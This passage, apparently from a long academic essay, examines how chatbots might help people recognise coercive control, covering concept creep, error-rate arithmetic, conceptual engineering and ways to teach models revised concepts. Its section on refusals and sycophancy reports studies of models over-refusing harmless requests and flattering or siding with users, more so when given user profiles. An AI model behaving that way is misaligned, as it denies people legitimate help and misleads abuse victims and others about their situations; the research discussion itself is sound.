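The main advantage of a chatbot is that it can respond to a person's description of what happened to them. A woman who looks up "jealous husband" in a search engine will find pages about jealousy, but if she describes the rules her husband sets for her, a chatbot can tell her that they suggest abuse. She can also use it at any hour and for as long as she likes. Prama and colleagues note that shame and fear of judgment keep many survivors from asking for help, and that ideas about masculinity make it even harder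 for men. Specialist help is also scarce. Prakash and colleagues knew of only three clinics in the United States that help victims of abuse carried out through technology.

A chatbot usually hears only one side. A controlling man could complain that his wife ignores his messages, ask what kind of abuse this is, and use the answer against her. Prakash and colleagues set aside 54 of the 193 questions in their sample as possibly coming from abusers, including a request for spyware that works on a recent iPhone. But an abuser who describes himself as a victim is harder to identify. Models that flatter users, or that find abuse in ordinary quarrels, make the problem worse. A friend who hears one side has the same difficulty, though she may know the husband or have seen the couple together.

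The danger that the husband will read the conversation is harder to address. He may know his wife's password, share an account with her or have installed a program that records her screen. He could learn from her messages that she has found out what his behaviour is called, which may be worse for her than if he found a search for marriage advice. Women whose partners watch everything they do have the most to gain from a private source of words, but they have little reason to think their phones are private.

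People also learn different things from one another than from a product. Farley's group could compare Wood's story with their own and choose a name for it together. A woman alone with a chatbot cannot tell whether "coercive control" fits other women's experience as well as hers, and she gains no allies by learning the term. Group discussion can also produce concepts that no model has learned. These are good reasons for a chatbot to direct her to other people, as Queerbot did by recommending communities, but weaker reasons to withhold the name until she finds them, since her husband may have cut her off from everyone she could have asked.

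The company whose chatbot supplies the name can also change the model or restrict access to it. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, the two systems that always declined the letter, were free only within tight limits, while DeepSeek and Qwen allowed much more free use. If a woman needs several long conversations before she trusts her own account of her marriage, and her husband controls her bank card, she could easily end up using one of the models that did worst in Chinese.

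## When words for harm are applied too widely

A chatbot that mentioned coercive control whenever someone complained about a partner would never miss a victim, but it would also tell many people in ordinary unhappy marriages that their partners were abusing them. Psychologists were worrying about the overuse of words for harm several years before ChatGPT came out in 2022. Many of them discuss it as concept creep, the spread of harm-related concepts to milder cases and new kinds of cases.

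### Vertical and horizontal creep

Nick Haslam, a psychologist at the University of Melbourne, introduced the term "concept creep" in a 2016 article. *The Most Dangerous Creep On Campus* (2016), by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, abridges the article and comments on it. Creep is vertical when a concept extends to less severe cases and horizontal when it extends to a different kind of case. "Refugee", for example, crept horizontally when it came to include people who had fled environmental disasters as well as those who had fled conflict. The table shows three of Haslam's examples.

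| Concept | Earlier meaning in psychology | Horizontal creep | Vertical creep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullying | Repeated, intentional aggression against a weaker child | Adults at work, aggression online | Single or unintended acts, or acts between equals |
| Trauma | Physical injury | Psychological injury from a terrible event | Injury from common or less dangerous events |
| Abuse | Physical or sexual mistreatment, mainly of children | Emotional abuse, abuse between adults, neglect | Treatment that an outside observer might find innocuous |

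Official definitions show how the meaning of "trauma" has changed. In 1980 the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, the DSM, required an event that "would evoke significant symptoms of distress in almost everyone", and generally excluded marital conflict. A later definition from a US government agency covers any event or circumstances that a person experiences as harmful and that have lasting adverse effects on them.

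Psychologists added emotional abuse to the concept of abuse, including domineering and possessive behaviour between partners. Without this horizontal creep, coercive control could hardly count as abuse, since under the older meaning a husband who never hits his wife does not abuse her. Calling a single request for someone's location coercive control would be vertical creep, because Evan Stark's concept requires a sustained pattern.

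Haslam also noticed that researchers increasingly let the victim decide whether a concept applies. The psychologist Dan Olweus, who pioneered research on bullying, came to think that the targeted student should have the final say on whether there was an imbalance of power. This protects people whom teachers or officials tend to disbelieve. But a chatbot that adopted the same rule could not disagree with a user, since it usually receives only the account of the person who feels wronged.

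### Measuring creep in text

To test Haslam's claim, Vylomova, Murphy and Haslam (2019), in *Evaluation of Semantic Change of Harm-Related Concepts in Psychology*, used about 870,000 abstracts from psychology journals. For each decade they sampled 50 uses of a word and represented each use by a vector, a list of numbers calculated from the words around it. They then compared every pair of uses by cosine similarity:

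cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A low average means that writers use the word in very different contexts, which the researchers took as a sign of a broad meaning.

"Addiction", "bullying" and "harassment" had broadened in meaning since the 1990s. "Addiction", for instance, moved away from narcotics and towards gaming and smartphones. But "trauma" hardly changed and "prejudice" narrowed somewhat. The result for "trauma" is surprising because the word was almost 25 times as frequent in these abstracts in 2018 as in the 1970s, according to *The Creeping Concept of Trauma* (Haslam and McGrath, 2020). *Semantic changes in harm-related concepts in English* (Vylomova and Haslam, 2021) repeated the analysis with a newer method and found that the same three words had broadened, while "trauma"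 and "prejudice" stayed roughly the same. The changes were less evident in a collection of American books, newspapers, magazines and broadcasts. Some later summaries are less careful and list all five words as having broadened.

This method mainly detects horizontal creep. To detect vertical creep, *Semantic Shifts in Mental Health-Related Concepts* (Baes, Haslam and Vylomova, 2023) scores thousands of words for severity, from 2 to 18, based on how unpleasant and how agitating 1,827 Americans had rated them. If the average score of the words within five places of "grief" falls over time, that counts as vertical creep.

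In general American English, the words around "addiction", "grief", "stress" and "worry" became milder between 1970 and 2016. In the psychology abstracts, only "addiction" and "anger" showed this trend at first, while the words around "stress" became more severe. "Stress" and "worry" also showed the trend once the researchers controlled for the growing number of nearby medical words, such as "disorder", which have high severity scores. "Distress" showed no such trend in either collection, and earlier work had found "anxiety" and "depression" appearing in more severe contexts, the opposite of what the theory of concept creep predicts.

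The index also measures the tone of the surrounding words rather than the seriousness of what happened. If therapists write more about recovery from rape, calmer words will surround "trauma" even though the events are as bad as ever. Baes, Haslam and Vylomova (2024), in *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications*, suggest also counting how often writers put an adjective such as "severe" or "serious" before a term. If this becomes more common, the term alone has probably weakened.

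Not all official definitions have loosened either. Haslam, Tse and De Deyne (2021), in *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization*, describe a review of studies that diagnosed the same people under successive editions of the DSM. The review found no general tendency for later editions to diagnose more people, although the criteria for some conditions, including autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, had widened. Concept creep therefore seems real for particular words, but a word's connection with harm is not enough to show that its meaning has broadened.

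### Rare cases and wider categories

One possible cause of creep, which has little to do with politics or moral argument, is that people apply a concept more widely when examples of it become rarer. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 people at Harvard 1,000 dots ranging from purple to blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. After 200 dots, they made blue ones rarer for some participants, who then began to call purple dots blue. In further experiments, this happened even when the researchers warned participants that blue dots would become rarer, or paid them to be consistent. When blue dots became more common, participants applied the word more narrowly.

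The same thing happened with moral judgments. Participants acted as members of an ethics board and decided whether to allow 240 proposed studies. As clearly unethical proposals became rarer, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones. Levari and colleagues point out that a shopper is right to adjust her idea of ripe fruit to what the shop has, but a radiologist should not start finding tumours in healthy patients when few patients are ill.

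They take no position on whether the wider concepts of abuse or bullying are good, but their results show that people can widen a category without learning anything about the new cases. The wider category may still be right, because someone who sees fewer beatings may pay more attention to the rules a husband imposes on his wife.

Rarity does not always have this effect. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) note that in most research on visual search, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, because they become more cautious about reporting one. If raters who label conversations for an AI company see very few abusive relationships, they might start to find abuse in ordinary quarrels or stop noticing real abuse, and it is hard to predict which. A model trained on their labels could learn either error.

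### Dilution or moral learning

*Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale* describes two common accounts of the growing attention to harm. One, often associated with the left, is that societies are noticing mistreatment they used to tolerate. The other, often associated with the right, is that people are becoming fragile and quick to see themselves as victims.

Haslam's own view is mixed. Broader concepts can bring treatment to people whose suffering had no diagnosis and make it possible to object to a domineering manager. They can also turn everyday experiences into illnesses, make serious harms seem trivial and encourage people to think of themselves as damaged. Haidt's comments are much more hostile than the article he abridged. He writes that anyone can now claim to have been traumatised by anything, whereas Haslam, discussing prejudice, says he is not advocating a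 return to a narrower concept. Interviewed for McBain's (2022) *How “trauma” became a front in the culture war*, Haslam said that academic psychologists like him do not expect to have much impact outside their field.

Niemi and Young (2016) object that even Haslam focuses more on the drawbacks of wide concepts than on what happens when people fail to identify real abuse. The history of sexual harassment supports their objection. Judges in the mid-1970s who held that harassment was a personal matter must have thought the women's claims stretched discrimination law too far.

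Experiments and surveys have measured some effects of broad concepts, but not whether those effects are good. Haslam and colleagues report that people with broader concepts of mental illness have more favourable attitudes to seeking help, which is an advantage only if they need help. They also cite research on workplace sexism in which people with broader concepts of sexism and sexual harassment were more likely to think the woman deserved compensation. An official who thought this way might have approved Carmita Wood's claim for unemployment benefits. But the people with broader concepts also judged the men's behaviour to be more deliberate, and a broad definition of harassment is not evidence of a particular man's intent.

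Overuse, like neglect, can make a concept unavailable to the people it was supposed to help. Gaslighting means manipulating someone into doubting her own memory or sanity. If people use the word for any disagreement about the past, a woman whose husband hides her keys and tells her she lost them can no longer use it to explain what he is doing, because her friends will think she means an argument.

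### Refusals and sycophancy

A language model can apply a concept of harm too widely in what it refuses as well as in what it says. Over-refusal means turning down a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. For example, someone might ask how to find out which devices are logged in to their account, and a model might refuse because a stalker could ask something similar. A model with this fault can still do well on tests that contain only harmful requests. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, a model that refused to write any letter of apology would always have declined to write the woman's letter. Llama found more abuse than GPT in Prama and colleagues' relationship posts, which may be because Llama applied the concept of abuse too widely or because GPT applied it too narrowly.

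There is more direct evidence for a different fault, the tendency of models to side with the user. Researchers call a model sycophantic if it flatters people or agrees with them too readily. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) uses the term "social sycophancy" for affirming a user's actions, perspective or self-image, which a model can do even while rejecting a particular claim. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes ELEPHANT, a test for four forms of it: validating the user, softening criticism, accepting the user's description of the situation, and taking the user's side in a moral conflict whichever side that is. To detect the last form, researchers give a model both people's accounts of the same conflict and check whether it tells each person they are not at fault. Both answers could be correct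 if nobody did anything wrong, so the test is most informative when one person clearly did.

The 2025 paper also reports two preregistered experiments, with a total of 1,604 participants, on the effects of discussing personal disputes with an AI. Even brief conversations with a sycophantic model made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more. Since developers use people's ratings to train models, this trust could make sycophancy worse.

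Willingness to repair a relationship is usually good after an ordinary quarrel, but it can keep a victim of coercive control in the relationship. A sycophantic model is also bad for her if she blames herself, because it will accept her description of her husband as loving and herself as selfish, and help her apologise. The same model will agree with another woman who calls her husband a gaslighter when he is only forgetful. Because it accepts each woman's description, it misses abuse in the first case and affirms abuse that isn't there in the second.

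Stored information about a user can add to the effect. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that adding a user profile was associated with increases in agreement of 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini, but no significant change for GPT 5.1. Someone who has complained to a chatbot about her boyfriend for weeks may find that it agrees with her more readily than it did at first.

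Training a model to agree less can make it too critical. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes a way to reduce sycophancy and also reports over-criticalness, so readers can see the trade-off. Harsher answers might help a man who wants approval for shouting at his wife but hurt a woman who already believes everything is her fault.

### Two error rates

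Missing real cases and raising false alarms are separate errors, and a test has to measure both. Suppose 1,000 people describe a troubled relationship to a model, and 100 of them face coercive control. The model flags 90% of those 100 and 20% of the other 900, which gives 90 correct flags and 180 false ones, so only one flag in three is correct. If developers cut the false alarm rate to 5% without losing any correct flags, the number of false flags falls to 45 and two in three flags are correct. The model misses 10 victims in both cases.

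In general, if a share π of users face coercive control, the model flags a share *s* of them and a share *f* of everyone else, the proportion of flags that are right is:

π*s* / (π*s* + (1 − π)*f*)

The result depends heavily on who the users are. On a helpline where 60% of callers face coercive control, 87% of the flags from the original model, with its 20% false alarm rate, would be correct. A developer who tested it only on helpline calls would greatly overestimate its reliability for the general public.

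Usually developers cannot reduce one error for free. If they make the model wait for stronger evidence, its false alarm rate might fall to 5% while the share of victims it flags falls from 90% to 60%. About 57% of its flags would then be right, but it would miss 40 victims instead of 10. Whether this is an improvement depends on how bad each error is. Let *m* be the harm of missing a victim and *a* the harm of a false alarm. If the chance that a user faces coercive control is *p*, staying silent has an expected cost of *pm* and raising the possibility has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*a*. It is better to raise it when:

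*p* > *a* / (*a* + *m*)

If missing a victim of coercive control is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a model should raise the possibility whenever the chance is above 10%. That threshold is too low for a model that tells a user that her husband is an abuser, because a mistake could end a decent marriage. It is more reasonable for a model that asks what happens when she ignores one of his rules. The question does little harm if he is merely insecure, and her answer helps the model tell the difference. How often a model should mention coercive control therefore partly depends on how it does so.

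### Ordinary words and therapeutic language

A model can make both mistakes, each with different people, and its average error rates may not show this. In another invented group of 1,000 users, 780 write in ordinary words and 220 use therapeutic terms such as "toxic", "boundaries" and "gaslighting", which the model treats as evidence of abuse.

| How the user writes | Victims flagged | Others flagged | Flags that are right |
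|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary words | 40 of 80 | 14 of 700 | 74% |
| Therapeutic language | 19 of 20 | 120 of 200 | 14% |

The model misses 41 victims, 40 of whom wrote in ordinary words, while 120 of its 134 false alarms were about people who used therapeutic language. If the developers respond to complaints about false alarms by making the model less likely to flag harm for everyone, it will miss more of the women who write plainly.

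Training could easily produce this pattern. In a model's training text, "gaslighting" and "toxic" probably occur near other words for abuse, so a model is more likely to use the term "coercive control" when a message contains them, whatever the husband did. Sycophancy would make this more likely still, because the model would accept the user's diagnosis. A woman who describes her husband's rules as worry about her safety uses no such words and offers no diagnosis of abuse for the model to accept.

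The two errors would probably affect different people. Someone who has had therapy or reads about relationships online is more likely to know the vocabulary, so she would get too much agreement. Someone without that background would get advice about jealousy. A controlling husband who presents himself as the victim would also benefit from knowing the vocabulary.

A test could check whether a model identifies gaslighting by the events in a story or by the words used to describe them. In one story, a husband moves his wife's keys every week and tells her that her memory is failing. In the other, he remembers a conversation differently from her and says so once. The tester would write each story once in plain words and once in therapeutic language, never using the word "gaslighting". A model that has the concept should apply it to both versions of the first story and neither version of the second.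 If its answers depend on the therapeutic language instead, more training text containing the word "gaslighting" could increase its false alarms without helping people who describe what happened in their own words.

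## Revising moral concepts as a remedy

The concepts of bullying and addiction broadened largely without a plan, whereas conceptual engineers try to improve concepts on purpose. One of their main methods is ameliorative revision, changing a concept so that it serves a stated purpose, such as exposing an injustice, better than current usage does. If a language model has learned a poor concept of domestic abuse from the people who wrote its training text, an obvious remedy is to design a better concept and get people and models to use it. This works only if a badly designed concept is the problem, and the designers can also make mistakes.

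### Haslanger's method

The method comes from Sally Haslanger, whose distinction between official definitions and the concepts people follow in practice helped to explain why some victims do not recognise abuse. In *Gender and Race* (2000), Haslanger explains that someone who asks "What is gender?" may want to know what people mean by the word, or what it refers to in the world. She asks instead what we need the concept for, and which concept would serve that purpose best. Ordinary usage matters to the answer but doesn't settle it. In the extreme case, a theorist introduces a new word and stipulates its meaning.

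For example, a police force might want a concept of coercive control to decide whom to arrest, while a charity might want one to decide whom to offer advice. The police need a narrower concept because their mistakes do more harm. Neither could find the right boundary just by studying how people use the term.

Haslanger wanted concepts of gender and race that would help people to fight injustice. Earlier attempts to define "woman" had run into two problems. There seems to be no character trait, experience or social role that all women share, and any definition risks treating some women as more genuine than others. She proposed that someone is a woman if and only if:

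1. people regularly observe or imagine her to have bodily features that they take as evidence of a female's role in reproduction;
2. the dominant ideology of her society marks people with these features as suited to positions that are in fact subordinate; and
3. this plays a part in her being subordinated in some respect.

Haslanger defines men in the same way, with privilege in place of subordination. Her definition of women is abstract enough to cover a Chinese woman of the 1790s and an American woman of the 1990s, whose societies subordinated them in very different ways. It also implies that a female whom nobody subordinates because of her sex is not a woman, and that feminists should hope for a world without women, though not without females. Haslanger accepts both results. She wants to understand oppression, and for that purpose, she writes, females who are not oppressed are "not the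 ones who matter".

Hardly anyone means this by "woman", and she does not claim otherwise. She later called her discussion of the method "confused and confusing", because it was unclear whether she was analysing existing concepts, investigating what they refer to or stipulating new meanings. Philosophers still disagree about how far one can revise a concept without changing the subject.

### Whom the definition left out

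In *Amelioration and inclusion*, Jenkins (2016) objects that Haslanger's definition excludes many trans women. Her premise, which she does not argue for, is that trans women are women. She describes four situations a trans woman might be in and works out what the definition implies for each.

| Her situation | Does she function as a woman, on Haslanger's definition? |
|---|---|
| She keeps her identity private, and others see her as a man | No |
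| She presents as a woman, but others see a man pretending to be one | No |
| Others accept her as a woman because they believe she has female bodily features | Yes, if she is subordinated because of this |
| Others accept her as a woman whatever they believe about her body | No |

This definition requires a woman to function as one most of the time, so a trans woman qualifies only if she is usually in the third situation. In the fourth, which is common in trans communities, the definition excludes her even if people subordinate her because they regard her as a woman, since their beliefs about her body play no part. Haslanger's defence of leaving out females who are not oppressed cannot justify excluding trans women. As Jenkins points out, they are severely oppressed, and much of that oppression involves other people's refusal to accept their gender.

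Jenkins's objection is awkward for Haslanger because Jenkins judges the definition by Haslanger's own purpose, though someone who rejects Jenkins's premise may not mind the exclusion. Haslanger had thought about such cases, since she says in a footnote that a male can function socially as a woman. The exact wording of her conditions caused the exclusion, and Jenkins found it by applying them to particular people's situations.

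Jenkins uses the same method but reaches a different result. She proposes two concepts of woman, one for a class that society imposes on people and one for a lived identity, and considers both equally necessary for feminism. *How to Solve the Gender Inclusion Problem*, a later paper, offers another theory of gender and claims that this theory solves the problem more directly than recent proposals by Elizabeth Barnes and Jenkins.

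### Changing the typical case

Haslanger and Jenkins both revise definitions. Rudolph, Shech and Tamir, in *Bias, Machine Learning, and Conceptual Engineering*, think that conceptual engineers should also revise prototypes, the typical instances or features that people associate with a concept. They divide the work into three tasks: find out which concept people use now, decide which would be better, and get people to adopt it. If adoption proves difficult, the engineers may reconsider which concept is better.

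A prototype can be a set of weights. The prototype for apples might weight red at 70%, green at 25% and yellow at 5%, even though a yellow apple fits the definition of an apple just as well as a red one. A language model trained on suitable text might assign roughly these probabilities to "red", "green" and "yellow" as the next word after "Apples are the colour". Rudolph and colleagues therefore think that models can provide evidence about human prototypes, whether or not models have concepts in any richer sense.

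A good definition can coexist with a harmful prototype. People who define rape correctly may still picture a stranger in a dark alley. Similarly, someone who knows that men can be nurses may still picture nurses as women and mistake a male nurse for a doctor.

Developers already try to remove stereotypes from what models write, which they call de-biasing. Rudolph and colleagues argue that this is conceptual engineering applied to prototypes, and that developers have to decide what result they want. About 85% of nurses in the United States were women in 2017. A model that portrayed 95% of nurses as women would exaggerate that share, while one that portrayed 85% as women would match it, but the share itself depends on social arrangements that could change. Some generalisations would remain true after such changes and still be unfair to apply to a particular person. For example, women are shorter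 than men on average, but it would be unfair for a basketball coach to turn a woman away for that reason without finding out whether she can play.

The same choices arise for domestic abuse. If nearly all of a model's stories about abuse have female victims, the model may underestimate how often men are abused. Matching the share of male victims in the stories to the best survey would correct that, but a model could still wrong a particular man by treating his account as less credible because most victims are women.

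Rudolph and colleagues also suggest using models to expose skewed prototypes. A researcher could ask a model for 200 stories about an abused partner, count how many show the partner being hit, and compare the result with what victims report in surveys. If the partner is hit in almost all the stories but many victims describe only threats and rules, the prototype is too narrow.

It would be harder to say whose prototype the researcher had found. Pretraining filters remove some people's writing more than others', and a model can exaggerate patterns in what remains. Rudolph and colleagues cite a set of images in which cooking was over 33% more likely to involve women than men, a disparity that a model trained on the images increased to 68%. They think it implausible that online text reflects radically different concepts from ordinary speech, because models and people show similar biases. That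 argument is fair for society as a whole, but a small community's prototypes could differ greatly from the average. Preference tuning also makes a model's stories partly reflect its developer's rules. An untuned base model would therefore be better for studying human prototypes, although a chatbot's users would encounter the tuned model's prototypes.

Rudolph and colleagues stress that changing a model's stories does not in itself change what its users think. They predict some influence, because so many people use these models and because researchers have found that media representations affect people's attitudes, but they report no experiment on chatbot users. They also discuss the philosopher Eleonore Neufeld, who doubts that anyone can usually change prototypes and would change beliefs about causes instead. In her example, people could still associate pit bulls with aggression but blame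 bad owners rather than the dogs' nature. Similarly, people might still picture an abused wife as someone who stays, but come to believe that she stays because she has no money of her own.

If models did change people's prototypes, they would usually do so without giving reasons. Kitsik's *Epistemic Paternalism via Conceptual Engineering* (2022) calls it paternalistic when conceptual engineers try to improve other people's thinking by shaping their concepts without consulting or openly persuading them. Who should decide on such changes remains an open question, especially since *Conceptual Engineering and the Politics of Implementation* (2021) argues that the power to enforce them quickly would conflict with liberal democracy.

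### Which gaps a revision can close

Whether a revision would help depends on why the concept is unavailable. If nobody has the concept, there is nothing to revise. In Fricker's account, Carmita Wood needed a new concept, and Farley's group supplied a new phrase. Haslanger's question is still useful in such cases, since the group chose the phrase by asking what it had to cover.

If the affected group already has a good concept, other people need to learn it. To understand Tyler Ford and other agender people, for example, strangers need to learn the account of being agender that these people already have, which does not need improving first. A philosopher or an AI company that revised it might spoil it with a neater definition that left out whatever they had not understood.

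People who reject a concept may fully understand it. In *Conceptual Engineering and Semantic Deference*, Pollock (2019) notes that someone can master both the old and revised versions of a concept and endorse only the old one. She might study the new version to find better ways of keeping others from adopting it, and a clearer definition would help her do that. A binding order, such as the 1977 ruling on harassment, can change what people do without persuading them.

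Improving a moral concept is not enough when another concept has taken its place. No better definition of rape would have stopped Brock Turner's friend from thinking that golden boys are not rapists. Jealousy can similarly take the place of coercive control, particularly where people regard jealousy as proof of love. Even if a campaign made "coercive control" ten times as common in the invented corpus of ordinary passages, "jealous" would still be the more likely name for the behavior.

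Revising the prototype is most useful in cases like these, because the label "golden boy" protects an accused man by clashing with people's picture of a rapist. The clash would be weaker if people pictured the typical rapist as someone the victim knows, whereas a better definition of rape might leave it as strong as before.

### Control and the right reasons

A well-designed concept has no effect until people use it. Podosky's *Can conceptual engineering actually promote social justice?* sets out four conditions for conceptual engineering to promote social justice. Engineers must be able to spread a revised concept deliberately through a large community. Its spread must be able to change social categories themselves, since how people classify one another affects how they treat each other and live. For at least some revisions, people must adopt the concept for the reasons that motivated it.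 All this must be possible without a high risk of harm.

Podosky compares three theories of what conceptual engineers change and finds that only one comes close to meeting the conditions. On that theory, which he attributes to Haslanger among others, engineers change our ways of representing things so that they serve certain functions. He does not conclude that revision is useless, but he takes no position on whether this theory is true.

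Podosky's demand for control seems too strong if it requires more than influence. Farley's group could not control what happened to "sexual harassment" after April 1975, but the phrase reached a national newspaper within months. He answers that without control nobody could reasonably predict which proposals would do good, so there would be no interesting way to choose between them. But people who cannot dictate what everyone else says can still compare proposals on partial evidence, for instance by asking victims which name fits their experience.

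The risk of harm is harder to dismiss, because a well-intentioned revision can still do harm. Podosky cites Teresa Marques's example of Nazi propaganda, which made "fanatical" a word of praise for soldiers. A developer has much more control over its model's vocabulary than Farley's group had over anyone's, and could spread a bad revision as easily as a good one.

Podosky's requirement about reasons draws on Pollock's work. People often let speakers they consider more expert correct their use of words. Pollock argues that some revisions fail if people adopt them only out of this kind of deference. Her main example is the extension of the concept of marriage to same-sex couples. Someone who accepts the wider concept only because dictionaries have changed may keep all her old beliefs about gay people. Pollock thinks the revision succeeds in her case only if she understands the new concept and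 prefers it to the old one because it is morally better. She would then keep using it even if expert speakers told her the word meant something else.

Pollock's claim is convincing for revisions that aim to change how people regard one another, and she limits it to some concepts. It would be too demanding as a general rule. Wood would still have received her benefits if an official had accepted harassment as a good reason for resigning only because a handbook said so.

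Deference is a weaker basis for accepting a term when a woman is learning about her own marriage from a chatbot. If she accepts the term "coercive control" only because the chatbot used it, she has no reason to keep it when another chatbot, or her husband, tells her that he is just jealous. A chatbot that explains how her husband's rules work together gives her something she can check against her own experience, so she can also reject the term for a good reason.

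### The case for plain speech

Flanigan and Davis (2022), in *Plain Language Politics*, think people should stop trying to revise concepts in politics. They argue that revisions are either so close to current usage that they are unnecessary or so far from it that people will not accept them. They expect many revisions to backfire, because people resist ideas they associate with political opponents and resent definitions that make them look guilty. Their evidence for this prediction comes mainly from research on partisanship, much of it American, and does not measure the effects of revising concepts.

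They also complain that educated elites design the revisions and then correct everyone else. In one of their examples, a young graduate called James tells Betty not to say "illegal immigrant". She stops saying it to avoid an argument, and he wrongly concludes he has changed her mind. This resembles Fricker's worry about marginalisation, since people like Betty have little part in forming the concepts others use to judge them. A chatbot that corrected millions of users could produce the same insincere agreement on a much larger scale.

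Flanigan and Davis recommend removing the disputed concept, describing the facts in words that both sides accept, and stating the moral judgment separately. A speaker would list what the controlling husband does, then add that it is wrong and that the police should be able to stop it. This is often good advice, because a police officer needs to know what the husband did, and a listener who dislikes feminist vocabulary may still object to a man who keeps his wife's bank card.

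The advice works less well if the shared words are the problem. Each of the husband's acts sounds minor in plain language, and a listener without the concept may consider them one at a time. Wood could have listed what the professor did, but the benefits office needed a category that counted as a good reason to resign. A name also helps people with the same experience find each other. Flanigan and Davis concede that plain speech has moral risks too, because it may reflect existing injustices.

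They support their case with two reforms of marriage law. They argue that reformers ended coverture, the doctrine that married women could not own property, without changing anyone's concept of property or marriage, partly by showing men that they could protect assets from creditors by transferring them to their wives. They infer that reformers could also have protected wives from rape without revising the concept of rape, by keeping "rape" for assaults outside marriage and creating a new category for sexual assault by husbands.

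The two reforms differ in a way that weakens the inference. Everyone already understood what owning a house meant, so a wife who wanted to own one could easily explain what she was asking for. But a wife who said that her husband had raped her was using a word that the law did not apply to husbands. The proposed new category would have been a new concept, which Haslanger counts as the extreme case of her method. It would also have suggested that what husbands did was not rape, and a legislature could have punished it more lightly.

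### Concepts with the wrong boundaries

The wife's problem does not fit easily into Fricker's account either, because people may have understood her accusation and simply denied that the word applied. Some philosophers have proposed the term "conceptual injustice" to supplement Fricker's. It covers the missing and unshared concepts she discusses, as well as existing concepts that carry traces of a group's domination or wrongly exclude someone. The older legal concept of rape did both. The term could become too broad if it covered every concept whose boundary disadvantages somebody, since even a fair definition of disability will exclude some people who would like the benefits. One would have to show that the boundary is unfair given what the concept is for, a question Haslanger also asks.

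Revision is the right remedy when people share a concept but draw it too narrowly for its purpose. The concept of rape was too narrow when it excluded rape by husbands, and the concept of domestic abuse is too narrow wherever people think it requires physical violence. A language model can have the same fault even if it defines coercive control correctly. If it recognises abuse in a woman's account of coercive control only after a tester adds a slap, a new term will not help, because it already has the term. It needs a wider concept of abuse, one whose typical cases include a husband who controls his wife but has never hit her.

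## Teaching a model a new or revised concept

Once people have agreed on a better concept, someone still has to teach it to the model. Suppose an organisation of migrant women extends the usual definition of coercive control to include threats and rules that rely on a partner's power over someone's right to stay in the country.

The revision is only an illustration, because official guidance in England already includes it. Solanki (2024) notes in *A Practical Guide to the Law in Relation to Migrant Victims* that statutory guidance counts threats about a person's precarious immigration status as coercive behaviour. A local procedure, Hertfordshire Safeguarding Adults Board's *controlling or coercive behaviour*, also lists refusing to renew a spousal visa. But a model may have learned the concept mostly from text that never mentions visas.

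To test the model, the organisation writes a message in plain words from a woman whose husband keeps her passport with his papers. When she visited her sister without asking, he said he might not bother with her visa form this year, and she wants to know how to make it up to him. A second message describes a husband who just forgot the form. The organisation then runs the four-step test of whether the model can define the concept, select it, name it unprompted and draw the right consequences. For example, the model should not tell the first woman that the law stops protecting her if she moves out. Leeds City Council's *What is coercive control?* explains that the offence now covers couples who live apart.

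| Method | What goes in | What changes in the model | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition in the prompt | A definition, perhaps with examples | Nothing | Space in each conversation |
| New word | About 2,000 pairs of answers | The numbers for one added token | Writing the answers |
| Fine-tuning | Up to tens of thousands of documents | Potentially every parameter | Writing and checking the text, and computing |
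| Editing | One rewritten statement | Selected parameters | Checking for side effects |

People who use a commercial chatbot without its developer's help can apply only the first method, because the others require access to the model's parameters.

### Waiting for the next model

The organisation could also publish its definition and wait for developers to collect it. Tests on recently coined words suggest this would be slow. *KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026) collected and dated 4,271 new Korean words, then tested 21 models on words from before and after their training cutoff, the date when a model's training text ends. The 13 commercial models correctly defined 34.7% of the earlier words and 11.1% of the later ones. Models often failed to learn even the words that appeared in time for the cutoff. Five models examined year by year defined only 13 to 30% of the words from their own cutoff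 year, perhaps because few people had used those words in writing yet.

A single sentence containing the word raised the score for later words from 11.1% to 31.2%. The models also chose the right word out of four options to fill a gap in a sentence 83.3% of the time. They could therefore often select a word they could not define, which is the reverse of the potemkin understanding found in older models.

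The form of a name also affects whether a model can define it. The commercial models defined about 37% of institutional terms, which are mostly strings of ordinary nouns, but only 27% of colloquial words, half of which are blends or abbreviations. A reader can work out some of the meaning of "coercive control" from its words, but could work out much less from an abbreviation that a community coined for itself.

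The migrant women's concept poses a further difficulty because it keeps its old name. *NEO-BENCH* (2024), a test in English, separates new words for new concepts, such as "long covid", from existing words with new meanings. *CNeo-Bench* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) includes 850 Chinese expressions with new meanings, such as "fish farming" for keeping several romantic prospects at once. GPT-5.1 defined 55% of these correctly. When it had to pick which of four sentences used the new meaning, it was right 96% of the time. The researchers ran the models without step-by-step reasoning, so the 55% may be low. The 96% doesn't show that a model would use the expression spontaneously, because all four sentences contained it.

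### Definitions and glossaries in the prompt

A definition in the prompt can greatly change a model's output. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) tested 870 pairs of words with instructions such as "letter means mouse". The model then completed sentences such as one about a cat chasing something tiny and gray. On average, the probability of the redefined word ("letter") rose from 0% to 59%, and that of the natural completion ("mouse") fell from 18% to 2%.

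Current models also seem good at applying definitions to longer questions. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* tested two GPT models on 1,244 questions that gave a word a new meaning, and found that the models rarely had trouble applying a definition they were given. Noticing that a definition is missing is a separate ability. A model that looks up unfamiliar terms needs it, because "coercive control" looks familiar and the model would otherwise have no reason to check whether someone has revised it.

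Models seem to follow a new definition more often when the prompt states it firmly. In *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026), models translated sentences after the prompt had given a word an unusual meaning. They applied that meaning about 75% of the time when the prompt used "means", but 57% when it used "may mean". Models may therefore follow an organisation's revised definition less often if the organisation honestly presents it as one view among several.

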